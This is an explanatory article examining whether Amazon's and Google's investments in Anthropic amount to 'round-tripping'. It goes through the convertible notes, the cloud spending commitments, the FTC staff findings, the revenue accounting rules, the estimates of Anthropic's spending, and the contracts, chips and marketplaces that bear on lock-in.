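# "Round-tripping" critiques of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic

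## The investments and the cloud contracts that came with them

Amazon and Google are among the largest investors in Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude language models. They also rent Anthropic the computers it uses to build and run those models. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google invested several billion more. Over the same period, Anthropic promised to spend billions of dollars on the two companies' cloud services, so a good part of the money seemed bound to return to the investors.

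Critics call this "round-tripping". Strictly, the term means sending money to a partner who returns it as purchases, in a deal with no real economic purpose, to make the sender's revenue look larger. The critics often use it more loosely, for almost any investment that comes back to the investor as sales.

### Why Anthropic needed so much computing power

A model like Claude consists of billions or even trillions of numbers, and developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers using an enormous amount of text. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection agency, says that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), the equivalent of roughly 112 million novels. Developers train models on large numbers of linked chips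 designed to do many calculations in parallel. These chips need dedicated networking, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the price would rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Investors had valued the whole company at nearly $5 billion in May 2023, according to *What is Anthropic?* (Confino, 2023). A finished model also needs chips to answer each question, a step called inference, so costs keep growing with the number of users. In October 2026 Anthropic made public its S-1, the registration statement a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the filing to put the company's total commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

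Very few young companies could build such facilities themselves. Alphabet, Google's parent, had capital expenditures of $13 billion in the second quarter of 2024 alone, mostly for servers and data centers. Developers therefore rent computing power from the data centers of cloud providers. The two most relevant here are Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. When the FTC staff published their report in January 2025, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, AI processors that the two companies design themselves, could be rented only through the designer's own cloud and were not for sale. Supply was also short in 2023, when some developers reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips.

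Cloud providers invest in the AI developers they supply partly because they can afford to. Venture capital firms, the usual backers of young companies, rarely spend in the billions, according to RightsTech's *Tech Giants Spend Billions on AI Startups*, a short digest of a Wall Street Journal article. Cloud providers have that kind of money, and investing gets them things a venture fund could not use: a very large customer, models to offer on their cloud marketplaces, where customers buy other companies' products, and a demanding user for their custom chips. Anthropic, for example, works with Amazon's chip designers on future generations of Trainium. In internal documents that the FTC staff read, one provider saw its partnership as a way to make sure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips. One provider also noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent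 the hardware to somebody else or use it internally.

Amazon had a more pressing reason to invest. Goldman's (2024) *Why Amazon’s multi-billion dollar AI alliance with Anthropic isn’t the game-changer* described the company as a laggard in generative AI that badly needed Anthropic's models. AWS still led the cloud market with 31% at the end of 2023, but Microsoft, which could sell OpenAI's models, had reached 24%. Google was in a different position because its own Gemini models compete directly with Claude.

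Both sides had ordinary commercial reasons to deal with each other. That counts against the strict charge of round-tripping, which requires a deal without a real purpose. It doesn't rule out the looser charge that Amazon and Google financed their own sales, because a seller can finance a purchase that the buyer needs.

### What Amazon and Google paid

In September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It paid $1.25 billion at once and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), from a review by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, identifies both payments as convertible notes. In November 2024 Amazon announced another $4 billion, which brought its total to $8 billion and left it a minority investor, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon just threw another $4 billion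 at startup Anthropic* (2024). The payments continued after that. Amazon invested the $8 billion in convertible notes from the third quarter of 2023 through the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a company quarterly report cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares under agreed conditions. Until it does, the investor is a lender to Anthropic and owns no part of the company through the note. Amazon's notes could turn only into non-voting shares, which give a claim on a company's value but no vote in its decisions. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that part of its notes had since become preferred stock, a class of shares that typically ranks ahead of common stock when a company pays out money.

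Anthropic will still have non-voting shares after its stock market listing. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "Class N" stock that has no voting rights, except where the law requires them, and whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". If a partner sells these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert into ordinary voting stock.

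The size and timing of Google's early payments are less clear. Mollman (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that Google paid $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, in a deal that became public in February 2023. Confino gives the same sum but dates it to the end of 2022. An October 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which the FTC staff quote, said instead that Google had "already invested $550 million in Anthropic earlier this year". Both figures could be right if Google bought shares more than once. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a series of share purchases and a side agreement that the two companies first signed in October 2022. But the British regulator redacted the amounts at the companies' request, so the discrepancy remains.

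In October 2023 Google pledged up to $2 billion more. It paid $500 million upfront and was to add $1.5 billion over an unspecified period, according to *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*, a news item that cites the Journal. In March 2025 the New York Times obtained court filings from an antitrust case against Google. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of the filings, Google had by then invested more than $3 billion, owned 14% of Anthropic and was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025. The $750 million was a convertible note that the two companies had agreed on in 2023, according to the Times text that Gruber (2026) quotes.

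| Date | Investor | Amount | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 or early 2023 | Google | $300 million or $550 million | Non-voting shares | Mollman; FTC |
| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | Convertible note | CMA |
| October 2023 (pledged) | Google | Up to $2 billion, with $500 million upfront | Split between shares and notes not public | *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives* |
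| March 2024 | Amazon | $2.75 billion | Convertible note | CMA |
| November 2024 (announced) | Amazon | $4 billion | Convertible notes | Associated Press; EconoTimes |
| September 2025 (due) | Google | $750 million | Convertible note | Data Center Dynamics |

### What Anthropic promised to spend, and how the criticism began

People have suspected since the first deal that the investments came with conditions. In February 2023, TipRanks relayed a Financial Times report that the terms of Google's investment required Anthropic to spend the money on computing from Google's cloud division. The claim rests on three unnamed people familiar with the matter, and it concerned one fairly small stake.

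The general critique dates from November 2023, when the Wall Street Journal published *Tech Giants Spend Billions on AI Startups* (Jin and Dotan, 2023), whose full headline ends "and Get Just as Much Back". The article compared the investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with the cloud bills of the companies they had invested in. It described a symbiosis in which the developers got money and computing power, the cloud providers got customers and a share in any success, and traditional venture capitalists were left out. It also included the defense the companies have kept to since, that the investments and the cloud contracts are separate agreements, each with a legitimate business purpose.

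Critics make three claims. The first is that Amazon and Google inflate their cloud revenue by booking their own money as sales. The second is that the spending promises and the work of adapting models to Amazon's and Google's chips tie Anthropic to its backers. The third is that control of AI is concentrated in very few companies when the firms that control a leading developer's supply of computing power also own large stakes in it.

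In January 2024, two months after the article, the FTC ordered Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to answer written questions about their partnerships. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency do this even when it has no law enforcement purpose. The companies supplied information up to September 2024, and the agency's technology staff published their report in January 2025. The report remains the main public account of these partnerships by people who had read the contracts and the internal documents.

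The report's limits affect the conclusions critics have since drawn from it. It gives the views of the staff, not necessarily those of the commissioners. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or attempt a full legal or economic analysis. To protect trade secrets, they also merged or anonymized much of what they had read, so a passage about "one" cloud provider may concern Microsoft and OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

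The FTC staff introduced a neutral term, "circular spending", for an investment that the recipient must largely spend on the investor's own services. As evidence, they listed each developer's cloud commitment, a contractual promise to spend at least a set amount with a provider. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting anything it agreed to after Amazon's last $4 billion investment, and at least $3 billion with Google. The minimum promised to Amazon equals the first $4 billion Amazon invested, and the minimum promised to Google is about 1.18 times the $2.55 billion investment that the staff listed for Google.

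These ratios are the best numerical support that the critique had in its early years, but they are less precise than they look. Although the staff had read the contracts, they took the commitment figures from public reporting, chiefly the article by Jin and Dotan, so the report does not independently confirm the newspaper's numbers. The staff also gave no period for either commitment, so it is impossible to work out what Anthropic owed in any one year. The CMA learned the size and length of the Google commitment but redacted both.

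The $2.55 billion figure also needs care because it adds the Journal's $550 million to Google's full $2 billion pledge, of which only $500 million was upfront money. When the Journal's article appeared in November 2023, Anthropic had received $1.25 billion from Amazon and about $1 billion from Google, or somewhat less if the Financial Times had the right figure for the early stake. It had promised to spend at least $7 billion, roughly three times as much. On these figures, the deals could not be a complete "round trip", in which the same dollars go out and come back, because Anthropic would have to fund most of the promised spending from later installments, other investors or its own customers. How far the charge about revenue holds depends on how much came from each.

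FTC staff found documents in which multiple companies appeared to treat investment and cloud spending as linked, despite the companies' defense that their investment and cloud agreements were separate.

Both companies committed much larger sums in April 2026. Anthropic announced that Amazon was investing another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow, and within days Google committed $10 billion, with up to $30 billion more, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*. The later installments depend on milestones, which are revenue targets in Google's case and computing capacity in Amazon's, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's cloud spending commitments have grown even faster than the investments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts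 them at a minimum of $110.0 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google.

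## Whether the returning money inflates cloud revenue

### What counts as round-tripping

The strict meaning of round-tripping comes from accounting fraud cases of the early 2000s. In one case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2002) charged three former executives of Homestore, a real estate listings website. The SEC alleged that Homestore paid suppliers $49.8 million, at inflated prices, in the first half of 2001. The suppliers spent $45.1 million of that on online advertising from a large media company, which then bought advertising from Homestore. Homestore recorded $36.7 million in revenue as a result, and a similar arrangement with another media company added $9.7 million. Together the deals overstated Homestore's advertising revenue for the first three quarters of 2001 by 64%.

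Homestore did this to report higher sales. According to the SEC, the executives knew the deals had "no economic substance" and lied to the company's auditors about them. All three agreed to plead guilty to related criminal charges.

Vendor financing, in which a seller lends to or invests in a customer so that the customer can buy its goods, is legal and common. The customer wants the goods and the seller delivers them. But sales may stop when the financing stops, and the seller may also lose the money it put in. FTC staff use "circular spending" for a narrower case, in which the customer must spend much of the investment with the investor. "Circular deal", the phrase most common in the press, is broader. Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) applies it to any investment in a business that then becomes a significant customer.

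In *Circular Sales*, the accountant Steven Bragg compared Amazon's 2026 investment in Anthropic with the fraud cases and concluded that it is not a textbook example, because Anthropic needs the computing power and AWS can supply it. He still put the deal in a "gray zone", because outsiders would need to know what Anthropic pays for the service, how much it must buy, and whether Amazon's future investments depend on Anthropic's spending.

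The remaining, looser criticism is that Amazon and Google finance their own sales, which makes their cloud businesses look stronger than they are. This is a serious problem only if the investments depend on Anthropic's spending with them, the companies count the returning money as revenue, the sums are large enough to matter, and Anthropic could not or would not have bought the computing without its suppliers' money.

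### The link between the investments and the cloud contracts

At least one cloud provider publicly defended the claim that the investments and the cloud contracts are separate by saying that different teams had handled them. Internal documents led the FTC staff to doubt this. In one of them, a provider listed its strategic reasons for its partnership, beginning with the chance of a large cloud commitment. The staff also reasoned that when a partner must spend the money on the provider's cloud, the provider is, to a significant extent, investing by supplying computing, which may reduce what it stands to lose.

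Separate teams can carry out a single strategy, so the public statement may be true but irrelevant. But the staff's finding is weaker evidence about Anthropic than critics tend to assume, because the anonymized documents could all come from Microsoft and OpenAI.

The 2026 contracts link Amazon's investment to Anthropic's cloud spending more explicitly. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported Amazon's new investment and Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion as parts of one deal. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's S-1, reported that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps. Each step becomes available when Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements. The public copy of the contract omits the capacity amounts, according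 to Rijo.

The April announcement had mentioned up to $20 billion in later investment. Amazon may have already paid the difference, since EconoTimes reports that Amazon's quarterly report lists $18 billion invested in total. That is $10 billion more than the original $8 billion, and the first payment under the new deal accounts for only $5 billion of the increase.

Google's terms tie its investment to cloud spending less directly. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties. Anthropic can work toward a revenue target by selling more Claude, whoever supplies the chips.

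Zinner also reports that Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free notes from its older loans to Anthropic, which have not converted into shares because of a limit on Amazon's ownership. When the notes come due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose a "set-off", keeping money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements and cancelling the same amount of debt.

The set-off ties the loans to the commercial relationship, but it doesn't create cloud revenue, because it applies to what Amazon owes Anthropic, while AWS revenue comes from what Anthropic is billed for cloud services. Overall, the link is plain in Amazon's 2026 contract and likely in the earlier deals, where the evidence is indirect.

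### How the accounting rules treat returning money

Deloitte's *6.6 Consideration Payable to a Customer* explains how ASC 606, a US accounting standard, treats sellers that pay their customers. If a seller gives a customer cash and the customer uses it to buy the seller's goods, the seller generally has to subtract the payment from its revenue.

In one example in the standard, a manufacturer sells $15 million of goods to a chain of stores and pays the chain $1.5 million to adapt its shelves. The manufacturer gets no separate good or service for that money, so it must reduce its revenue by 10%, recording $1.8 million for a $2.0 million invoice. If Amazon had simply given Anthropic $4 billion under a similar contract and Anthropic had spent exactly $4 billion on AWS, Amazon would have recorded no revenue from those sales.

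The rule makes an exception when the seller gets a distinct good or service in return, up to the fair value of that good or service. Deloitte gives the example of a company that sells a customer $10,000 of goods and pays the same customer $1,000 for a service worth $600. The company subtracts the extra $400 from its revenue, which leaves $9,600. If it can't reasonably estimate what the service is worth, it subtracts the whole $1,000.

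Amazon received convertible notes for its money, and Google received shares and notes. The core paragraphs of the rule refer to goods and services, and to shares that a seller gives its customer. In these deals, the customer, Anthropic, gave securities to the sellers, but the same logic seems to apply. An investor that pays a fair price for a stake has received something worth the money, so its cloud revenue should not be reduced. If it overpays, the excess looks like a payment to a customer. For example, if Amazon had paid $4 billion for notes worth only $3 billion, the extra $1 billion would come off its revenue. On $4 billion of sales, that would be 25 cents of every dollar.

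Amazon's gains on its Anthropic investment make it hard to argue that it overpaid. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion on September 30, 2026, about 13 times the $18 billion it had invested. These gains don't establish what the notes were worth in 2023, when Anthropic was a much riskier bet.

Amazon could also inflate its revenue by overcharging Anthropic for computing and investing the difference in the company. Bragg raised this possibility and found too little public information to rule it out. The FTC staff found some evidence against it. Some of the discounts that cloud providers gave their AI partners were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones, but the staff couldn't compare them with the discounts that other large customers negotiate in private.

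A promise to spend isn't revenue. Sean notes that the money moves only as the provider delivers the capacity. Until then, the promise counts toward the provider's backlog, the total of contracted sales still to come, which investors watch as a sign of growth. Critics have a stronger case about backlog than about revenue. Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Circular Psychosis*, citing The Information, estimates that $748 billion of the large cloud companies' backlog, about half of the total, depends on Anthropic and OpenAI. This backlog can comply with every accounting rule, but both customers need outside money to pay what they've promised.

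The investments have had a much larger effect on reported profits, through revaluation gains, which an investor records when a stake it still holds goes up in price. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, points out that this was more than the growth in Amazon's operating income that quarter. Alphabet reported roughly $28.7 billion of similar gains, mainly on private holdings that Anthropic reportedly dominates.

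Amazon's gains on its Anthropic notes are not cloud revenue, and no cash changes hands. Anthropic records the opposite entry, a charge, because the notes can convert into shares and become a larger liability as those shares gain value. Cape Fear Advisors put that charge at $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion on September 30, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. An assessment of Amazon's business performance should exclude these gains, but they are not evidence that AWS overstated its sales.

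### How much Anthropic spent

If the accounts are in order, the revenue claim depends on how large the returning money is relative to cloud revenue. AWS had revenue of $90.8 billion in 2023, up 13%, and $107.6 billion in 2024, up 19%, according to Amazon's annual results. Suppose Anthropic spent its first $4 billion commitment evenly over five years, starting in 2024. The actual period isn't public, so five years is an assumption. That would be $0.8 billion a year, or 0.7% of AWS revenue in 2024. Without it, AWS would have grown by 17.6% that year instead of 18.5%.

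In 2025 the effect on growth would disappear unless the customer's spending rose again, because the same $0.8 billion would be in the revenue of both years. When the commitment ran out, growth would fall by a similar amount.

Anthropic spent more every year, but the exact amounts are hard to establish. Amazon's and Google's filings include its purchases only within larger totals, as Cape Fear Advisors observes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The most specific estimates come from Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. His *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* cites a source with direct knowledge of billing, who said that Anthropic spent $1.35 billion on AWS in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

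| Period | AWS revenue | Anthropic's AWS bill (Zitron's estimate) | Share of AWS revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $107.6 billion | $1.35 billion | 1.3% |
| January to September 2025 | About $93 billion | $2.66 billion | 2.9% |

If Zitron's source is right, Anthropic accounted for at most 1.5 percentage points of AWS's growth in 2024, assuming it spent nothing in 2023. In the first nine months of 2025, it probably accounted for about two points of the roughly 18% growth. That is a lot for one customer, but AWS would have grown quickly without it. Anthropic's AWS bills for the two periods add up to $4.0 billion, half of the $8 billion Amazon had agreed to invest.

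The research firm SemiAnalysis reached a compatible conclusion using its own models of data centers and chips. In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why AWS was not yet benefiting much from Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic's cloud spending in the second quarter of 2025 was less than half of OpenAI's, and that a large share of it went to Google. They believed Google Cloud handled most of Anthropic's inference. They also expected three new AWS campuses, built to train Anthropic's models, to push AWS's growth above 20% by the end of 2025.

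The same spending would be a larger share of revenue at Google, because Google Cloud is smaller than AWS. Google Cloud had revenue of $43.2 billion in 2024, so a bill the size of Anthropic's AWS bill would have been about 3% of the total. There is no comparably precise estimate of what Anthropic paid Google, so the claim that this money inflates cloud revenue is harder to test for Google, although it may have been stronger there.

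By 2026 the sums were no longer small relative to cloud revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's minimum commitments, spread over the length of the contracts, equaled 1.5% of Amazon's total revenue and 4.1% of Alphabet's. These percentages understate the commitments' importance to the cloud businesses, because total revenue includes Amazon's retail sales and Alphabet's advertising. The Amazon commitment averages about $11 billion a year, a tenth of AWS's 2024 revenue. The Google commitment averages about $16.5 billion a year, more than a third of Google Cloud's 2024 revenue, though both clouds have grown since.

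Shareholders can't easily see this dependence. Amazon names Anthropic in its latest quarterly report, but Alphabet's 2026 filings refer only to "a private company".

### Whether Anthropic would have bought the computing anyway

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue, according to Zinner. Even if it had spent all its revenue on computing, investors or lenders would have had to cover about half the bill. For that period, the critics are right that Anthropic's revenue from customers did not cover its cloud use.

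A year later the same computing costs were about $9 billion, or 55% of the half-year's $16.3 billion in revenue, which left about $7 billion for everything else. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. He also notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, which implies it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Most of the money it raised can't have gone back to Amazon and Google, because Anthropic hasn't spent it.

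In *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, Zitron takes the 2026 investments as proof of weak demand. Amazon and Google had just pledged up to $65 billion more to Anthropic, and he argues that suppliers don't do this when "real, meaningful demand exists". He blames the shortage of computing on desperate cloud companies rather than on users. In *AI's Circular Psychosis*, he adds that Anthropic and OpenAI can't pay their bills without constant new investment.

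The accounts for the first half of 2026 contradict him on Anthropic's ability to pay its current bills. The company also had many more customers. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic announced the Amazon deal in April, it said its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that heavy use was making its service less reliable. Even if a customer has plenty of demand, a supplier may invest in it to get a share of the profits or to avoid losing it to a rival.

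Zitron's suspicion has some basis, though. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, so part of the revenue Anthropic uses to pay its cloud bills comes from its cloud providers.

It is harder to say what would have happened in 2023 and 2024 without Amazon's and Google's money. Anthropic might have raised it elsewhere, as it did in September 2025, when it closed a funding round of about $13 billion. But few other investors were making investments of that size in 2023. With less money, Anthropic would have trained smaller models and rented fewer chips, and it might have rented them from another provider. Google was Anthropic's preferred cloud provider in 2023 and 2024, according to Ontiveros and colleagues, so Amazon's investment probably won it some business that would otherwise have gone to Google. That would raise AWS's revenue without creating new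 demand for computing.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was buying more computing than its long-term contracts provided. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion that quarter, and that $5 billion of short-term computing moved Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss. A company that bought capacity only to please its investors would have no reason to pay for more capacity at short notice.

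According to the same filing, Anthropic's computing commitments total $895.4 billion, about 13 years of its revenue at the third quarter's pace. Some of those contracts allow Anthropic to cancel, and its revenue may keep growing quickly. If growth slows, the cloud providers would face the usual risk of vendor financing on a very large scale, because their sales to Anthropic and the value of their stakes could fall at the same time.

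## Whether the contracts tie Anthropic to its backers

Every cloud customer has some switching costs. The claim that Amazon and Google have tied Anthropic to themselves is serious only if leaving would cost so much that Anthropic keeps buying from them when another supplier would suit it better. That cost can come from contracts, software written for one company's chips, a need for the supplier's money, or sales through the supplier's marketplace.

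### Contracts

Some of the agreements that the FTC staff studied gave the cloud provider exclusive or preferential treatment. Others required the developer to treat the provider's cloud as well as it treats other clouds or its own service. At least one agreement barred the developer from releasing a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, and from attracting customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there.

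The staff name the companies in only one exclusive deal, Microsoft's with OpenAI. Anthropic rented from both Amazon and Google, so neither was its sole cloud provider. But the staff found that "multiple partnerships" restricted how the developer could work with other cloud providers or companies. They studied three partnerships, two of which were Anthropic's, so at least one of Anthropic's must have included such a restriction. The public report doesn't show how strict it was.

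The staff also suspected that developers accepted longer spending commitments than they otherwise would have, because the investment and the computing came as a package. Their table of commitments has no dates, but their discussion of switching costs cites Jin and Dotan for the length of Anthropic's first contract with Amazon, which was for $4 billion over five years. If Zitron's billing figures are right, Anthropic had spent the whole $4 billion by September 2025, about two years into the contract, so the minimum did little to tie it to Amazon. However, the $4 billion excludes anything Anthropic promised after Amazon's second investment.

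The contracts Anthropic signed later are much tighter. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article by 龙 that relays a Reuters report on a draft of the S-1, puts Anthropic's non-cancelable commitments to all hosting and computing suppliers at $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic owed Amazon and Google alone more than four times as much. The table combines Sean's figures from the amended S-1 with Zinner's account of the exit terms.

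| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | As above, and for any capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
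| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference, which the contracts call a "true-up".

Together, the Amazon and Google minimums average $27.5 billion a year. That is six times Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, but about 41% of its annual revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The payments are unlikely to be spread evenly, since the providers are still building much of the capacity. If the payments rise over time, they will be easy to meet while revenue grows quickly but much harder if growth stops. Across all suppliers, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than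 a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace.

Anthropic's own customers have committed to spend far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

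Anthropic gets a lower price in return for its long commitments. The $5 billion of short-term computing it bought in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing that Rijo quotes. So even without the minimums, leaving Amazon or Google suddenly would be expensive.

### Chips and software

A developer can copy a trained model's weights to any data center, but the software that runs the model is harder to move. Chips differ in memory, in how quickly they exchange data and in which calculations they do efficiently. To switch to a different type of chip, engineers have to rewrite the code that controls it, change how they split the model across thousands of chips, and check that the answers are still right and arrive fast enough.

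The software tools are also tied to particular chips. The FTC staff note that CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, works only with Nvidia's chips, and that Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. Amazon and Google rented out their chips only through their own clouds at the time, so a developer that relied on those chips would have had to change its chips and its cloud together.

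The staff cite OpenAI as an example of how long a move can take. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and apparently was still moving them 17 months later. This is weak evidence that moving is difficult, because it rests on a note attached to one change in the public code for GPT-2, an old model that OpenAI may have had no hurry to move.

Anthropic has already done much of this adaptation. It runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and manages them "as a single, fungible pool", according to the S-1 passages quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. If the chips are as interchangeable as this suggests, Anthropic can move a good deal of work between suppliers without starting from nothing. But the phrase comes from a document written to sell shares, and some work is surely easier to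 move than other work. Answering users' questions takes many separate groups of chips, which a developer can shift one group at a time, while training a large model needs a huge number of closely connected chips in one place. Anthropic also has to repeat part of the adaptation for each new generation of chips.

TPUs have become easier to get without using Google's cloud since the FTC report. Anthropic has committed to more TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, and Google is only one of the providers, according to Zinner. Anthropic could therefore leave Google Cloud for another TPU supplier and keep most of its software, but it would still depend on Google's chip designs.

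Joint chip design similarly benefits Anthropic while making it harder to leave Amazon. Anthropic can ask Amazon for features that suit its models, and a chip that fits them well does more work for the same money. One participant in the FTC study estimated that joint design had improved the performance of the cloud provider's chips for their price. But the better Trainium suits Claude, the more Anthropic gives up by moving to a chip designed for other customers. Anthropic accepts this switching cost in exchange for a better product, so the arrangement is a poor example of a supplier trapping a customer.

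### Money

Anthropic no longer needs Amazon and Google as investors the way it did in 2023. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that it raised $30 billion in February 2026, in a round led by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue. The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* reports that a later round raised $65 billion at a valuation of just under $1 trillion. Amazon supplied $5 billion of that. Based on public figures, Amazon and Google have together supplied roughly $32 billion, less than a quarter of what Anthropic has raised.

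Sean reports that Anthropic had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September 2026. That is about twice its total computing payments for the next year, before counting any revenue. Amazon and Google have offered up to $35 billion in additional financing, which would cover about half a year of those payments. This financing is useful, but Anthropic could manage without it for now.

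Outside investors can replace Amazon's and Google's money but not their data centers. Those investors presumably value Anthropic so highly in part because it has secured so much computing capacity, much of it from Amazon and Google. A serious dispute with either company could therefore make it harder for Anthropic to raise money from anyone else.

### Sales through the cloud marketplaces

Anthropic has become more commercially dependent on cloud marketplaces, which supplied 48% of its revenue (about $7.8 billion) in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' account of the S-1. Most of the increase had happened by 2025. The share was 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙, whose figures cover only Amazon and Google. The 2026 figure is for cloud marketplaces in general and may include Microsoft's. Neither account breaks down the total by provider, so it is unclear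 whether Amazon or Google accounts for more of Anthropic's sales.

Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in marketplace fees in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of sales there. In return, it reaches companies that already have an account with one of them and often prefer not to approve a new supplier. In the draft filing, Anthropic described this reach as an advantage that no single organization could easily build.

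If Anthropic left a marketplace, it wouldn't lose all the sales made there. According to the S-1 passages that Rijo quotes, it contracts directly with these customers and pays the cloud provider a fee. Some customers would follow it, but others would choose a different model on the cloud they already use. Amazon and Google both offer their own models.

The cloud providers also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay in collecting these payments could hurt its cash flow. It also acknowledged that relying on a few partners may create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing. The providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how much capacity they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

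This form of dependence is the hardest to end by spending money. Anthropic can pay another company for chips, but it can't quickly buy the relationships that Amazon and Google have with their cloud customers.

### Whether several suppliers make Anthropic freer

Anthropic's best answer to the charge of lock-in is that it buys from two rivals, Amazon and Google, and has kept adding other suppliers. AllMind reports that in November 2025 Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In 2026 Anthropic began renting computing capacity from SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month according to SiliconANGLE (2026). According to the later S-1, the figure is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic also sells Claude on all three of the largest clouds, so a customer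 who leaves AWS for Google or Microsoft can keep using it.

This is good evidence that the contracts are not exclusive. It also weakens any threat Amazon or Google might make, because Anthropic can place its next order with a competitor.

The minimum payments limit that freedom, however. Suppose Anthropic is spending exactly the minimum with Amazon, and Google offers to do $3 billion of the same work for $2.4 billion. If Anthropic accepts, it pays Google $2.4 billion and still owes Amazon $3 billion, so it spends $2.4 billion more for the same work. Suppliers can therefore compete only for the computing Anthropic needs beyond its minimums.

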